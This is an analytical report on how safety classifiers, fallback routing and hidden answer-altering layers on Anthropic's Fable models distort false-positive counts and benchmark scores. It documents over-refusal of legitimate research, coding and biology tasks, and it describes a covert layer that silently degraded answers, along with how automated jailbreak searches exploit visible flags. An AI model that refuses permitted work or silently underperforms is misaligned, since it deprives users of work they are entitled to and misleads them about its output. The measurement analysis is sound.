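Labelling a sample of flagged requests requires a rule for what counts as a mistake, and people can disagree about that rule even when they agree about the request. For this reason, An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) label controversial prompts separately in their test set, PHTest. Without such a label, a test set reflects its creators' policy, and a developer with a stricter policy will seem to over-refuse.

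In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". A blocked request for legitimate research therefore doesn't count as a false positive if Anthropic intended to block it. Anthropic gives two examples of beneficial research that is hard to tell apart from weapons work. To make some live vaccines, scientists have to grow the virus that the vaccine will protect against. To develop captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even after Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, it intentionally kept blocking professional research of this kind in Fable 5.

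Requests in the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks although they are probably benign, are harder to classify. In June, Anthropic described these blocks as deliberate and in the same passage called them false positives. Under the later definition in the system card, a deliberate block might not count as a false positive. To interpret a false positive rate for a system with a large safety margin, a reader needs to know whether the developer counted these blocks.

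A hypothetical vaccine laboratory has 100 legitimate requests blocked in a month. Sixty are professional virology that the policy covers, 30 fall in the safety margin, and the classifier misread the other 10. The developer could report 10 false positives, or 40 if it counts the safety margin, but the laboratory lost all 100 answers.

The policy may still be right. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a developer who believes that has a reason to accept blocking many requests from honest researchers. Anthropic also argued that without a very broad classifier, it would have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. These are reasons to accept the losses, but they are just as strong if the developer counts the laboratory's 100 lost answers. A separate count of legitimate requests blocked under the policy would let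 outsiders judge the decision. That count would require some evidence of who the user was, since it's often impossible to tell from the text of a request whether its purpose is legitimate.

### Fable's figures since launch

Anthropic has changed Fable's guard layers several times since June 2026 and published a figure or a description for most of the changes, but the figures measure slightly different things.

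| When | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More flags on benign coding and debugging, with no number |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing |
| September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |

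The launch figure, which Anthropic based on early data, is the share of sessions that were flagged. Anthropic said that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests" but did not estimate how many of the flagged sessions were harmless. The figure also included intended fallbacks, because the company had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to go to the weaker model.

Fable's classifiers weren't necessarily a hundred times as strict as the system that flagged 0.05% of requests. The 5% figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and Fable's classifiers covered hacking and attempts to copy the model as well as weapons.

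The launch figure was out of date within a month because the July classifier flagged more harmless requests in routine programming, which is a large part of what people use these models for.

Anthropic has described August's 85% reduction in two ways. At the time, it said the update had reduced "biology-related fallbacks" by that much across its products. If that means all such fallbacks, then harmful and professional dual-use requests, which still trigger a fallback, can't have made up more than about 15% of the original total in those tests. At least 85% of what the launch classifier caught would then have been material that Anthropic was later willing to let through. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said more narrowly that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, we can't use the figure to work out what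 share of the original fallbacks were harmless.

A student or a nurse benefits under either description, while a research biologist may see almost no change.

Anthropic also describes the 60% figure for cybersecurity in two ways. It first says that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", then that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The two reductions would normally differ, because interventions include correct blocks. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a policy change that lets people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. It still redirects penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission) and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

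A more permissive policy and a more accurate classifier can produce the same drop in interventions. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 45 times on searches for vulnerabilities and 55 times on ordinary debugging. If the new ones allow all the searches and intervene 40 times on debugging, there are 60% fewer interventions. Judged by the old policy, under which blocking the searches was correct, mistakes fell only from 55 to 40, or 27%. Judged by the new policy, they fell from 100 to 40. A security engineer gets more work done either way, but only the fall from 55 to 40 would be evidence that the classifier had become better at recognising ordinary debugging. Anthropic doesn't give the real split between searches and debugging.

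These percentages can't be combined into a current fallback rate without knowing which topics caused the fallbacks at launch. From a starting rate of 5% of sessions, the August update alone would have cut the rate to 1.6% if biology caused four-fifths of the fallbacks, but only to about 4.2% if it caused one-fifth. This assumes that no session had more than one kind of fallback. The July classifier had also raised the rate by an unknown amount before the August update.

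Anthropic's comparisons put a rough upper limit on that July increase. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. If the 60% cut is measured from the stricter July safeguards, Fable 5.1 produces 40% as many false positives as they did, so the July level must have been less than two and a half times the launch level. This holds only if Anthropic counted false positives the same way in both comparisons, which the change of policy makes uncertain.

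Even after the cut, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on November 9, so customers who want a current rate should measure it by sending their own requests to the new model.

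## What do blocked questions do to benchmark scores?

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves. When a guard layer blocks a task or reroutes it to a fallback model, the tester must decide how to score it, and that decision can greatly change the model's ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second when the testing company Vals AI counted the fallback model's answers. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

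### Three ways to count

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, and the guard layers reroute m of them to a fallback model. The main model solves u of the tasks that it handles alone, and v of the rerouted tasks also end in a correct answer. The three scores are

blended = (u + v) / n

strict = u / n

answered-only = u / (n − m)

A blended score measures how often a customer with fallback switched on gets the right answer from the whole pipeline. A strict score is the share of the benchmark that the main model completes without another model's help, which is roughly what a customer without fallback would get. An answered-only score measures how often the main model is right when the guard layers don't stop it.

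The blended score minus the strict score is v/n, the share of all tasks solved with the fallback model's help. When a tester publishes both scores but not the number of rerouted tasks, this difference gives the minimum share that were rerouted. On GPQA Diamond the difference is 37.62 points, so the guard layers must have rerouted at least 37.62% of the questions. They can't have rerouted more than 44.44%, because Fable answered 55.56% correctly by itself. Its answered-only score was therefore between 89% and 100%.

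By the same figures, the guard layers lowered a customer's score on this test by at most 6.8 points with fallback, because a bare model can't score above 100%. Without fallback, they lowered it by at least 37.6 points, assuming Fable would have solved at least as many of the rerouted questions as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 did.

### Why an average barely moves

Vals AI also combines several benchmarks into an overall index, on which Fable scored 75.14% blended and 74.92% strict, a difference of 0.22 points. GPQA Diamond must have had little or no weight in the index, because even at a weight of 1%, its fall alone would have lowered the index by almost 0.4 points. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks that fallback mainly affected: GPQA, the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two broad tests of academic knowledge, MMLU Pro and MMMU.

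The small change in the index is good news for customers whose work resembles its tests, but a chemist would learn much more from the GPQA scores.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable before its launch, includes more science in its index. It recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. Anthropic reported a lower rate for its users, under 5%, but it counted sessions rather than tasks, and most people ask fewer hard science questions than a benchmark contains.

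Artificial Analysis published a blended score of 53% for Fable on Humanity's Last Exam, where its safeguards triggered on 9% of questions. Fable's strict score must be at least 44%, since the fallback model can have added at most 9 points. That model, Opus 4.8, scored roughly 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the rerouted questions, Fable's strict score would be about 49% and its answered-only score about 54%. Fable would still beat Opus under strict scoring, but by about 3 points instead of 7.

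### Working back from two scores

Vals AI gave more detail when it tested Fable 5.1 in September, with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallback models. For some benchmarks, its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores and the number of tasks the fallback models assisted with, which is enough to calculate the remaining figures.

SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Of its 262 tasks, 195 used fallback. The blended score of 22.90% corresponds to 60 solved tasks and the strict score of 10.69% to 28, so 32 of the 195 rerouted tasks were solved. Fable handled the other 67 tasks alone and solved 28, or 41.8%.

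On Terminal-Bench 2.1, only 23 of 267 tasks used fallback. The scores of 85.02% and 79.03% correspond to 227 and 211 solved tasks.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that used fallback | 195 of 262 (74.4%) | 23 of 267 (8.6%) |
| Blended score | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | 227 of 267 (85.0%) |
| Strict score | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | 211 of 267 (79.0%) |
| Answered-only score | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
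| Success on tasks that used fallback | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |

On Terminal-Bench the three scores are within 8 points of each other, and all three show the model solving most of the tasks. On SRE Bench the answered-only score is almost four times the strict score. Someone who saw only one SRE score could think Fable 5.1 was poor at this work or fairly good at it, depending on which one they saw.

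Fallback also affected two legal benchmarks, where few people would expect a biology or cybersecurity classifier to matter. Legal Research Bench fell from 55.29% blended to 54.33% strict, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark fell from 6.67% to 5.83%. The second fall is an eighth of the blended score, but it may reflect only one task, since the percentages would fit a drop from eight solved tasks out of 120 to seven.

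### The tasks that are left

Fable 5.1's 41.8% on SRE Bench covers only the 67 tasks it handled alone. It reflects the model's ability without the guard layers only if those tasks were about as hard as the 195 that were rerouted. If the bare model would have solved only 20% of the rerouted tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be about 26%. The full-benchmark score could be anywhere from 10.7%, if the model would have failed every rerouted task, to 85.1%, if it would have solved them all. The same calculation for Terminal-Bench gives a range of 79.0% to 87.6%, so the answered-only score there must be close to the bare model's score.

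The success rate on the rerouted SRE tasks may be low because those tasks are harder, because the Opus models are worse at this work, or because they struggled to take over tasks that Fable had already begun. An outsider can partly separate these explanations by running the fallback model alone on all 262 tasks. If Opus solved 40% of the 67 tasks that weren't rerouted and 16% of the 195 that were, the rerouted tasks would be harder for Opus, and probably for Fable too. If it solved about 16% of both groups, there would be little evidence that they differ in difficulty.

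Anthropic's launch results also suggest that flagged tasks can be unusual. R&D World (2026) lists the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores from the company's system card as 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same card that 20.9% of Fable's attempts hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus partway through. Mythos beat Opus by 5.3 points. If it had the same advantage on the flagged attempts, rerouting a fifth of all attempts should have lowered Fable's score by about 1.1 points, but Fable finished 3.7 points behind Mythos.

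A loss that large would require Mythos to beat the pipeline by about 18 points on the flagged attempts. Perhaps the classifiers flagged tasks where the stronger model helps most, or perhaps switching models mid-task itself lowers the score. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since it is only a few points. Still, these results are a reason not to estimate the loss from two models' overall scores.

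In biology, it is easier to see which kinds of tasks get through. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks the day the model was released, for a total of 10,552 attempts. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes the immune system, and it refused some analyses of how human genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused tasks on model organisms like zebrafish, and it seldom refused to write routine data-processing code. A score that counts only answered tasks on such a benchmark would mostly measure performance on model organisms and routine code.

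On TxBench-PP, one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks, so each answer would move a score based only on answered tasks by 14 points. LatchBio decided it could not easily quantify the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, because so few tasks were left and the tasks each model attempted differed in difficulty. Instead, it described individual tasks, including one where Fable 5.1 noticed that a tool's default setting would count genetic changes that were too small to qualify, and Opus 5 did not. Examples like this can show that Fable 5.1 reasons better on some tasks, but not how often.

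Sometimes the blocked questions are the easy ones. PeerRank, a benchmark run by the AI governance company Caura.ai, has ten models grade one another's answers out of 10. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned blank answers to six of 200 questions in a July run without fallback. The other models gave the blanks about 1 out of 10, and Caura.ai included those grades in the average. Fable came third with 8.35, behind Opus 4.8 (8.48) and Claude Sonnet 5 (8.44), although it won the largest share of head-to-head comparisons.

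If every question counts equally, leaving out the six blanks raises Fable's average to about 8.58. Replacing them with answers that score 9.2, close to Opus's average on factual questions, raises it to about 8.60. Fable would rank first either way. The 8.58 figure is slightly lower because it excludes questions that strong models tend to answer well. In an earlier run, the refused questions included the difference between DNA and RNA and how a cell divides. Caura.ai had not run the test with fallback, so first place is a prediction, and the margin would be only about 0.1 points out of 10.

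One partial remedy is to score every model on the same set of tasks, as Agents' Last Exam did with the tasks that Fable handled alone. This prevents one model from getting an easier test than another, but it doesn't make the remaining tasks representative, because Fable's classifiers still determined which ones remained.

### When nearly every task is flagged

The extreme case is *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), in which a software agent is given a working program and its documentation and must write a new codebase that behaves the same way. The agent can organise the code as it likes. A large set of automatically generated tests then compares the behaviour of the two programs.

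A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts Fable 5's fallback rate on ProgramBench at 100%. At that rate, the blended score reflects only the pipeline's use of Opus 4.8, the strict score is zero regardless of Fable's ability, and the answered-only score is undefined because its denominator is zero. Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark to test software development as a whole, but it requires working out what a finished program does from the outside, which resembles reverse engineering, something attackers also do. That resemblance may have triggered the cybersecurity classifier.

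A smaller test had a similar problem after Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity classifier in July. Fable's guard layers reportedly rerouted 9 of the 12 debugging tasks in the coding benchmark BridgeBench, which scored all nine as zero, so Fable could get at most 25%. The result is a poor measure of Fable's debugging skill, but a programmer without fallback who sent the same 12 tasks would have had much the same experience.

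A benchmark's subject doesn't reliably predict whether its questions will be blocked. In June, the software security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks that measure whether a model can write safe code, and the model didn't refuse any of them. All three scores are identical when nothing is flagged. Vals AI, by contrast, reported that Fable refused nearly all of its cybersecurity and biology questions. A classifier designed to catch attacks might reasonably allow requests to write safe code, but Endor Labs ran its test before the July change, so its result may no longer hold.

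### The case for each score

The blended score is arguably the right main score for people who use Fable in Anthropic's apps, where fallback is automatic. A chemistry student who saw only the strict GPQA score might conclude that 93 other models would serve her better, when the app would probably have answered more than nine in ten of the questions correctly. But a blended score reflects the work of two models, while competing models are scored individually. It also makes blocking seem to do little harm if the fallback model is good. A developer could reroute half of a benchmark and lose very few points, even though customers who paid for the stronger model often weren't getting it.

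Strict scoring removes that advantage, and it suits a company whose software stops working when a request comes back empty. But it gives no credit for a good answer from Opus. If a benchmark includes tasks that the developer's policy forbids, strict scoring also lowers the score when the guard layers block those tasks as intended.

The answered-only score is useful to customers whose requests rarely trigger a classifier. For a company that writes payroll software, Fable's success on unflagged coding tasks may be the most relevant number available. But as a general ranking, the answered-only score is the easiest of the three to distort, because a classifier that blocked the hardest tasks would raise it. This could happen without the developer intending it, since dangerous tasks are often difficult.

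Testers can publish both the blended score and the strict score, along with the number of rerouted tasks. Readers can then calculate the answered-only score and the success rate on rerouted tasks, as with SRE Bench. They can also calculate the highest and lowest scores the bare model could have had. This takes no extra runs, but the tester has to record which model answered each task.

### What one number hides

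That record is easy to lose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations. UK AISI's documentation page *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect by default treats a refusal as ordinary output, which typically scores zero and is then "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". A tester can therefore publish a strict score without meaning to. In Caura.ai's earlier run, its software logged all 110 of Fable's calls as successful, including four that returned no words, because a refusal arrives as a normal web response.

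Inspect can now record which model produced each answer, or stop with an error when a model refuses. Even so, small differences in setup can change what a score means:

- Inspect's fallback option works only through Anthropic's own API. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, Inspect ignores the option and shows a warning, so the same command can produce a blended score in one place and a strict score in another.
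- Some of Inspect's agents retry a refused request up to three times by default, and others don't retry at all. A task that gets through on the second try counts as solved.
- When fallback succeeds, Anthropic's API doesn't report which category of classifier declined the request. A tester who wants to know why tasks were flagged needs a separate run without fallback.
- Many benchmarks use another AI model to mark the answers, and that model can refuse too.

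The harness can make an even larger difference. On SpatialBench-Verified, another biology benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Other models don't follow this pattern. Outside the biosecurity tests, Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. A fallback rate measured in one harness therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another, and anyone reporting a strict score should name both the harness and the model.

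Error bars don't cover the effect of blocked questions. Vals AI calculates most of its error bars from the variation between tasks, and warns on its methods page that they leave out differences in deployment settings. Its error bar for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond is 1.94 points, while switching from blended to strict scoring changes the result by 37.62 points. The error bar describes how precisely Vals AI measured one score, but readers may mistake it for the full uncertainty about Fable.

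A blended score can also fall without any change to the model's weights. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares results from before and after the July classifier. On APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering benchmark, Fable dropped by about 10 points to 54.8%. The half that involves diagnosing faults from the records of running systems fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the half that involves connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. Mercor attributes the overall drop to the classifier.

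On APEX-Agents, which covers professional work outside software, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%, so a general decline in the model is unlikely. But Mercor doesn't report how many tasks were rerouted, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point fall came from more frequent rerouting and how much from the difference between Fable and Opus on each rerouted task.

### Reporting since the launch

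Reporting has improved unevenly. By September, Vals AI was publishing counts of rerouted tasks for some benchmarks alongside its blended and strict scores. The research group Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on Inspect, and its methods page has no rule for refusals or fallbacks. According to that page, a model gets no points on GPQA Diamond if its answer isn't in the required format, so a refusal would presumably get zero unless Epoch had switched on fallback. Epoch also publishes the full logs for many of its runs, so a determined reader could often check how refusals were scored.

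Anthropic's tables are clearer than they were about which version it tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that scores for its Fable and Opus models are "with safeguards on unless otherwise noted". However, three rows in the Fable 5.2 column, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, give a result from Mythos 5.2 instead of a Fable score. Anthropic labels these results, and they are informative about the underlying model. But Fable's safeguards intervene most in these two fields, so protein designers and security engineers will find no score in their field for the product they can buy.

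## What is lost when a layer changes the answer instead of blocking it?

A layer that alters requests or answers can make a model much worse at harmless work without causing any refusals. In one test, such a layer lowered a small open model's score on a set of maths problems by almost 37 percentage points, though the model refused none of them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a hidden layer of this kind and withdrew the layer within days.

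### Ways to alter an answer

The simplest method is to add text. A developer can put a safety prompt before the user's message or insert a short reminder while the model is writing out its reasoning.

Other layers change the user's words. Some paraphrase the request to disrupt any hidden attack. SmoothLLM, an early example from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked and returns an answer that agrees with the vote. Changing a few characters stops many machine-generated attacks, but it also breaks sums and variable names in ordinary requests. If the layer changes 10% of characters, a request that depends on ten exact digits will keep them all in only about 35% of copies.

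A layer can also edit the output, either by replacing passages in a finished answer or by influencing each word as the model generates it. SafeInfer takes the second approach by running a deliberately unsafe copy of the model alongside the original. It subtracts the copy's score for each possible next token from the original's, which makes tokens that the copy scores highly less likely. The unsafe copy can presumably do arithmetic too, so the subtraction may also penalise a correct digit.

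Steering changes the model's activations. In its basic form, it replaces the activations h at some layer of the network with

h′ = h + λr

where r is a direction associated with a behaviour such as refusing, and λ sets the strength of the push.

The last method is a small add-on to the weights. The usual kind, a low-rank adapter, adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. Because W itself doesn't change, a developer can switch the adapter on for some requests and off for others.

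### Why refusal counts miss the loss

If a layer makes the model get a sum wrong or write a worse essay, a refusal count still records the result as a normal answer.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) introduces a steering method of the same name and compares it with other defences. The results for Google's Gemma 2 9B show how far refusals and quality can diverge. GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the altered model's answer, with the unaltered model set at 50%.

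| Gemma 2 9B | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K | MATH | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.0% | 79% | 44% | 50.0% |
| With Surgical steering | 87.6% | 68% | 41% | 40.2% |
| With Circuit Breaker | 81.6% | 73% | 39% | 40.4% |
| With AlphaSteer | 79.2% | 79% | 43% | 48.5% |

Surgical steering removes the part of the steering vector associated with false refusals. This seems to have worked, because Gemma answered more of the harmless questions in XSTest than before. But Gemma also lost 11 points on GSM8K, and its answers won only two in five comparisons. A tester who counted only refusals on XSTest would have reported an improvement and missed these losses. Some of the lost maths answers could be refusals, since the table doesn't separate those from wrong answers.

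### Safety reminders

In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted refusals on maths problems. They inserted safety reminders at different points as DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small reasoning model, worked on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Where the reminder goes | MATH-500 solved | MATH-500 refused | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 88.4% | 0% | 4.4% |
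| In the prompt | 63.2% | 0% | 29.2% |
| In the reasoning, every time | 79.6% | 0% | 31.6% |
| In the answer | 74.4% | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| In the reasoning, only when the model seems sure | 86.2% | 0% | 19.2% |

With the reminder in the prompt, the model solved 126 fewer problems and refused none. With the reminder in the answer, it solved 14 points fewer. Refusals can account for at most 9.2 of those points, so at least 4.8 came from answers that were simply wrong. (The paper's text gives the 14-point loss for the reminder in the reasoning, but the table puts that loss at 8.8.)

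The last row is the researchers' own method, SafeRemind. At the end of each line of reasoning, it measures the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is low when one continuation is much more likely than the others. If the entropy falls below a threshold, SafeRemind inserts a question about whether the request is safe, at most once per problem in the standard setting. The remaining loss of 2.2 points is 11 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The visible loss is clearer, since refusals of safe XSTest questions more than quadrupled.

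A reminder doesn't always lower scores this much. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) tested one on two Qwen3 models, placing it between the reasoning and the final answer. On AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 25.00% to 24.58%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 43.33% to 42.91%. With 30 problems and eight runs per setup, each fall amounts to one answer in 240. Scores fell slightly in all six comparisons, so there may be a small real effect, but it's much smaller than the 14 points DeepSeek lost with a reminder in a similar place. The wording and the model may matter as much as the position.

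As a control in the Qwen3 test, the researchers repeated the user's request after the reasoning instead of adding a safety reminder, and AIME scores rose by about 3 points. Extra text at that point therefore isn't harmful in itself. However, all of these problems contained distracting material, whose effect the repeated request could counteract.

Tests with distracting sentences give indirect evidence about layers that reword or pad a prompt. One irrelevant sentence, written to be mildly confusing, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's AIME score by 1.67 points when the model didn't reason at length and by 3.33 points when it reasoned for 4,096 tokens. A safety layer wouldn't add confusing sentences on purpose, but a clumsy paraphrase might have a similar effect and might do the most harm on problems that need the longest reasoning.

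### Steering and add-on weights

SafeInfer, which combines steering with the token subtraction described above, caused the largest loss in Kim and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek's score fell from 88.4% to 51.6% on MATH-500 and from 39.9% to 22.7% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The model refused nothing on either test, and it refused fewer safe XSTest questions than the unaltered model did. SafeInfer was designed for models that don't write out their reasoning, so this was a harsh test of it.

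In the AlphaSteer experiments, adding a fixed refusal vector to every request made Llama 3.1 8B resist every jailbreak tried, but its GSM8K score fell from 81% to 65%. It also answered only 4% of the safe XSTest questions, a failure any developer would notice. A method called CAST steers only when a prompt looks malicious, but all three models it guarded scored zero on both maths sets. The researchers say CAST mistook the maths problems for attacks and made the models refuse, an error that counting refusals would at least reveal.

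AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the request:

h′ = h + λΔh

The researchers choose the matrix Δ so that Δh is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for a sample of malicious ones. With this steering, Llama scored 84% on GSM8K, about the same as without it, and resisted 92% of jailbreaks, up from 48%. The method only protects harmless requests whose activations resemble the sample, so an unusual but legitimate request could still be steered toward refusal.

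*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty only at tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Many neutral tokens also fell on that side, and the model lost 16 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Another method in the study stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score. The first method did little damage when it steered towards compassion instead, so a developer can't assume that a method that does little damage with one steering vector will do little with another.

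*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), however, found that steering typically changed scores on MMLU and TriviaQA by less than 5%. But those tests mostly measure recall and need only short answers, so they might not reveal damage to a long chain of reasoning, where one bad step can spoil the result.

AlphaSteer tested a defence that uses add-on weights, Circuit Breaker (2024), which trains an adapter to disrupt the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. With the adapter, GSM8K scores fell from 81% to 48% on Llama, from 96% to 17% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 79% to 73% on Gemma. Circuit Breaker competes with AlphaSteer's own method, and the study may not have found the best settings for it. The differences between models are still a reason to measure an adapter on the exact model it will run on.

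These results don't predict what a commercial layer does to a frontier model. They suggest that the loss depends mainly on how much the layer changes answers to harmless requests, and that a developer can greatly reduce it by leaving those answers unchanged.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic's hidden layer was supposed to be that selective. In the original system card for Fable 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier language-model development, such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or chip design. Fable would still answer, without telling the user about the limits. The card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and add-on weight changes as possible methods but gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

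Anthropic estimated that the layer would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The average user would have lost almost nothing, but those organisations could have lost a lot. If each sent an average amount of traffic, together they would account for about 0.1% of all requests, and the layer would have altered about 30% of theirs. If each sent ten times the average, it would have altered about 3%.

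Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might not match their models' abilities, and it expected the developers most willing to break its terms of service to ignore a written ban. It later explained why it had hidden the layer, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

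There is a real technical argument for silently worsening an answer instead of visibly blocking it. Many automated jailbreaks try thousands of variations on a prompt and keep the ones that get past the classifier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a visible flag gives such a search a clear signal, while a slightly worse answer is much harder to score. The post also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards too. Fable could have pretended to search a program for flaws and reported none. One answer is that an honest defender who got that report would conclude that the program was safe.

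Objections came within hours of the launch on June 9, 2026. Ready (2026), who develops a small travel app and trains his own search-ranking models, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that if Fable gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. He misread the estimate as 0.03% of developers rather than of traffic, but his main complaint doesn't depend on the number.

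Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that it would widen the imbalance of power, because Anthropic kept the full model for its own frontier research. The LessWrong post raised a measurement problem. Users can't report a false positive that they can't see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers. Its author added that friends in AI safety research were hesitant to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the layer.

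On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was making the change because users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. It warned that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

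The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues from the users' side for a visible layer over a hidden one. By his reasoning, a hidden layer that affects 0.03% of requests does more harm than a visible one that affects ten times as many, if people start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. That harm is real, although no benchmark would measure it, and it extends to people whose requests the layer never altered.

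In the revised system card, Anthropic adds that early prototypes of the hidden version caused "repeated reasoning failures" in deployed copies of the model. The company monitored the launched version for signs of distress in the model and found no increase, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the model's answers.

### Designs that can detect the loss

A developer can measure this loss by giving the model the same tasks with the layer on and off. Because the layer may produce a new answer to every task, the developer can't reuse the answers from the run without it, as they could with a layer that only blocks. Suppose that in 500 tasks the layer turns 40 successes into failures and 25 failures into successes. The net loss is 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points. To see how many results change by chance alone, the developer can run the model twice without the layer and count the tasks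 whose results differ.

The "off" condition has to be the unaltered model. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a corrected steering vector whose scores mostly stay within a few points of the original vector's. That comparison shows that the correction sacrifices little performance, but both models in it are steered. The loss from steering itself has to be measured against the unsteered baselines, which the paper also lists.

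Testers can use blind grading for the many tasks that have no single right answer. A grader sees two answers in random order, without knowing which came from the altered model, and picks the better one. If the layer does no harm, each version should win about half the time. AlphaSteer's win rates on its three models were close to even, at 48.1%, 48.1% and 48.5%. Graders also need to check the work rather than only read it, since a program with a subtle bug can look as good as one without.

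Matched prompts can show whether a layer reacts to a particular subject. The tester writes two versions of a task that differ only in the feature that might trigger the layer. For example, both could ask for help with the same bug in a training program, with one program training a large language model and the other a weather model. If a₁ and a₀ are the unaltered model's scores on the triggering and neutral versions, and b₁ and b₀ are the scores with the layer, its effect is

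D = (b₁ − b₀) − (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose the guarded model solves 55% of the language-model versions and 75% of the weather versions, a gap of 20 points. If the unaltered model solves 70% and 75% respectively, 5 of those points come from the tasks or the model itself, and the layer causes the other 15.

### Testing without an unaltered model

An outsider usually has only b₁ and b₀, which makes the 20-point gap hard to interpret. The model may be less capable in one subject, or its training may have led it to give less help there than it could. Running the same pairs on another company's model gives a rough idea of whether one version is harder, but the two models may have different strengths.

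An outsider also can't use the upper limit that works for layers that only pass or block, because it requires a count of flagged tasks, which a hidden layer doesn't report. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks every week can reveal only changes that happen after the first run. Fable's hidden layer was there on launch day, so there was no earlier public version to compare it with. Even a clear drop in scores could come from an ordinary fault in the service.

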